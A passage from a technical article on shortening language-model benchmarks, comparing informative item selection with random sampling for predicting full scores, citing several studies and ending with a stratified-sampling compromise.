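|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.167 / 0.155 | 4.9 / 4.8 |
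| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.103 / 0.064 | 2.1 / 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.240 / 0.157 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 / 0.150 | 2.6 / 3.9 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.183 / 0.084 | 2.9 / 3.2 |

ATLAS used fewer items than the random test and estimated ability at least as accurately on every benchmark, but the random test predicted the score better on three of the five. Li and colleagues reconstructed the scores in both cases, so the differences come from the items and the test length.

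Test length explains some of these differences. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, an estimate of the TruthfulQA score from 48 random items would be off by about 3.0 points, which is worse than ATLAS. On GSM8K, however, an estimate from 70 random items would be off by about 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 for ATLAS, so choosing informative items seems to have made score prediction worse on that benchmark.

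On WinoGrande, the reconstruction itself probably adds error. The plain pass rate on 100 random items from a bank of 1,045 should differ from the full score by at most 3.8 points on average, with the maximum at a pass rate of 50%. The reconstructed scores were off by 4.9 points. ATLAS had nearly the same error with 32 items as with 70, which also suggests that systematic prediction error is larger than sampling error.

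The ability results can't reveal such a problem, because the reference ability and the short test's estimate come from the same response model. The full score is a stricter check because it doesn't depend on that model.

### Where random items did as well or better

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting full-benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of items and using regression to predict the missing results did better than most of the other methods. This suggests that much of the benefit credited to careful selection can come from better prediction with randomly chosen items.

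When the tested models were stronger than the calibration models, the methods' accuracy fell sharply, and few beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which follows the same idea as the corrected estimate in the third row of the first table, beat it consistently, though they describe the gains as generally modest. The example above also shows only a modest gain, from 2.3 to 2.0 points, even with perfect predictions.

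*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) confirms this for newer methods. In one experiment, the calibration models came from the bottom 50% or 70% by score and the test models from the top 30%. In the harder setting, the plain random average beat every method without the correction on all four measures of accuracy. When the test models resembled the calibration models, both the random average and the corrected estimate did significantly worse than the other methods. The best method therefore depends on whether the tested model resembles earlier ones, and an evaluator of a new frontier model can't assume that it does.

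Reconstruction has mixed results even when items are chosen at random. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) compares a Rasch reconstruction with the plain sample score on the same random items, leaving the tested model's whole family out of the calibration. The reconstruction was as good or better on legal, medical and mathematics benchmarks but much worse than all the other methods on WMT-14, a translation benchmark. This may be partly because translations have no natural pass or fail.

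When few models are available for calibration, selecting items often improves little on random sampling. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used 12 audio models to select items and six others to test the selection. Random sampling scored 0.891 and selection by item response theory scored 0.892 on a summary of the correlation with full scores across test lengths. With 200 random items, the correlation was 0.96. In the trials described earlier, Mandujano Reyes found no reliable advantage over random items with 12 models, and random items slightly outperformed the fixed marginal-information subsets of Spagliardi and colleagues on three of six safety benchmarks.

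Other ways of choosing a subset can beat a complicated selector. Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, used optimised random sampling and simulated annealing to search for subsets that reproduce the scores of already tested models. Their subsets estimated scores more accurately than those from earlier clustering methods. In the production study, the simple difficulty bands also did better than the clusters at 150 questions or more.

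### Choosing between unbiasedness and precision

Selecting informative items helps most clearly when the evaluator wants to estimate a capability. Random selection then wastes much of the budget on items whose outcomes are nearly certain, and the estimate depends on a response model whether the items are chosen for information or at random. For example, Fluid Benchmarking got much steadier estimates during training from selected items than from random ones.

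For a benchmark score, the arguments for and against an informative test are more evenly balanced. An informative test is worth the risk of bias when earlier models resemble the new one, calibration data are plentiful, and the budget is small. If the new model may be unlike the earlier ones, an unbiased estimate with an error of 2 points can be preferable to an estimate with an error of 1 point that relies on untested predictions.

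An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by running informative items more often while giving every item a known chance of selection. In the 500-item example, the best allocation of this kind randomly selects about 121 of the 200 harder items and 79 of the 300 easier ones. The evaluator then weights each group's pass rate by its share of the benchmark. The typical error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for a simple random sample, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the response model is wrong. Running 79 easier items is also just enough to detect that the model passes 90% of the easier items instead of 95%, because that gap is about two standard errors.
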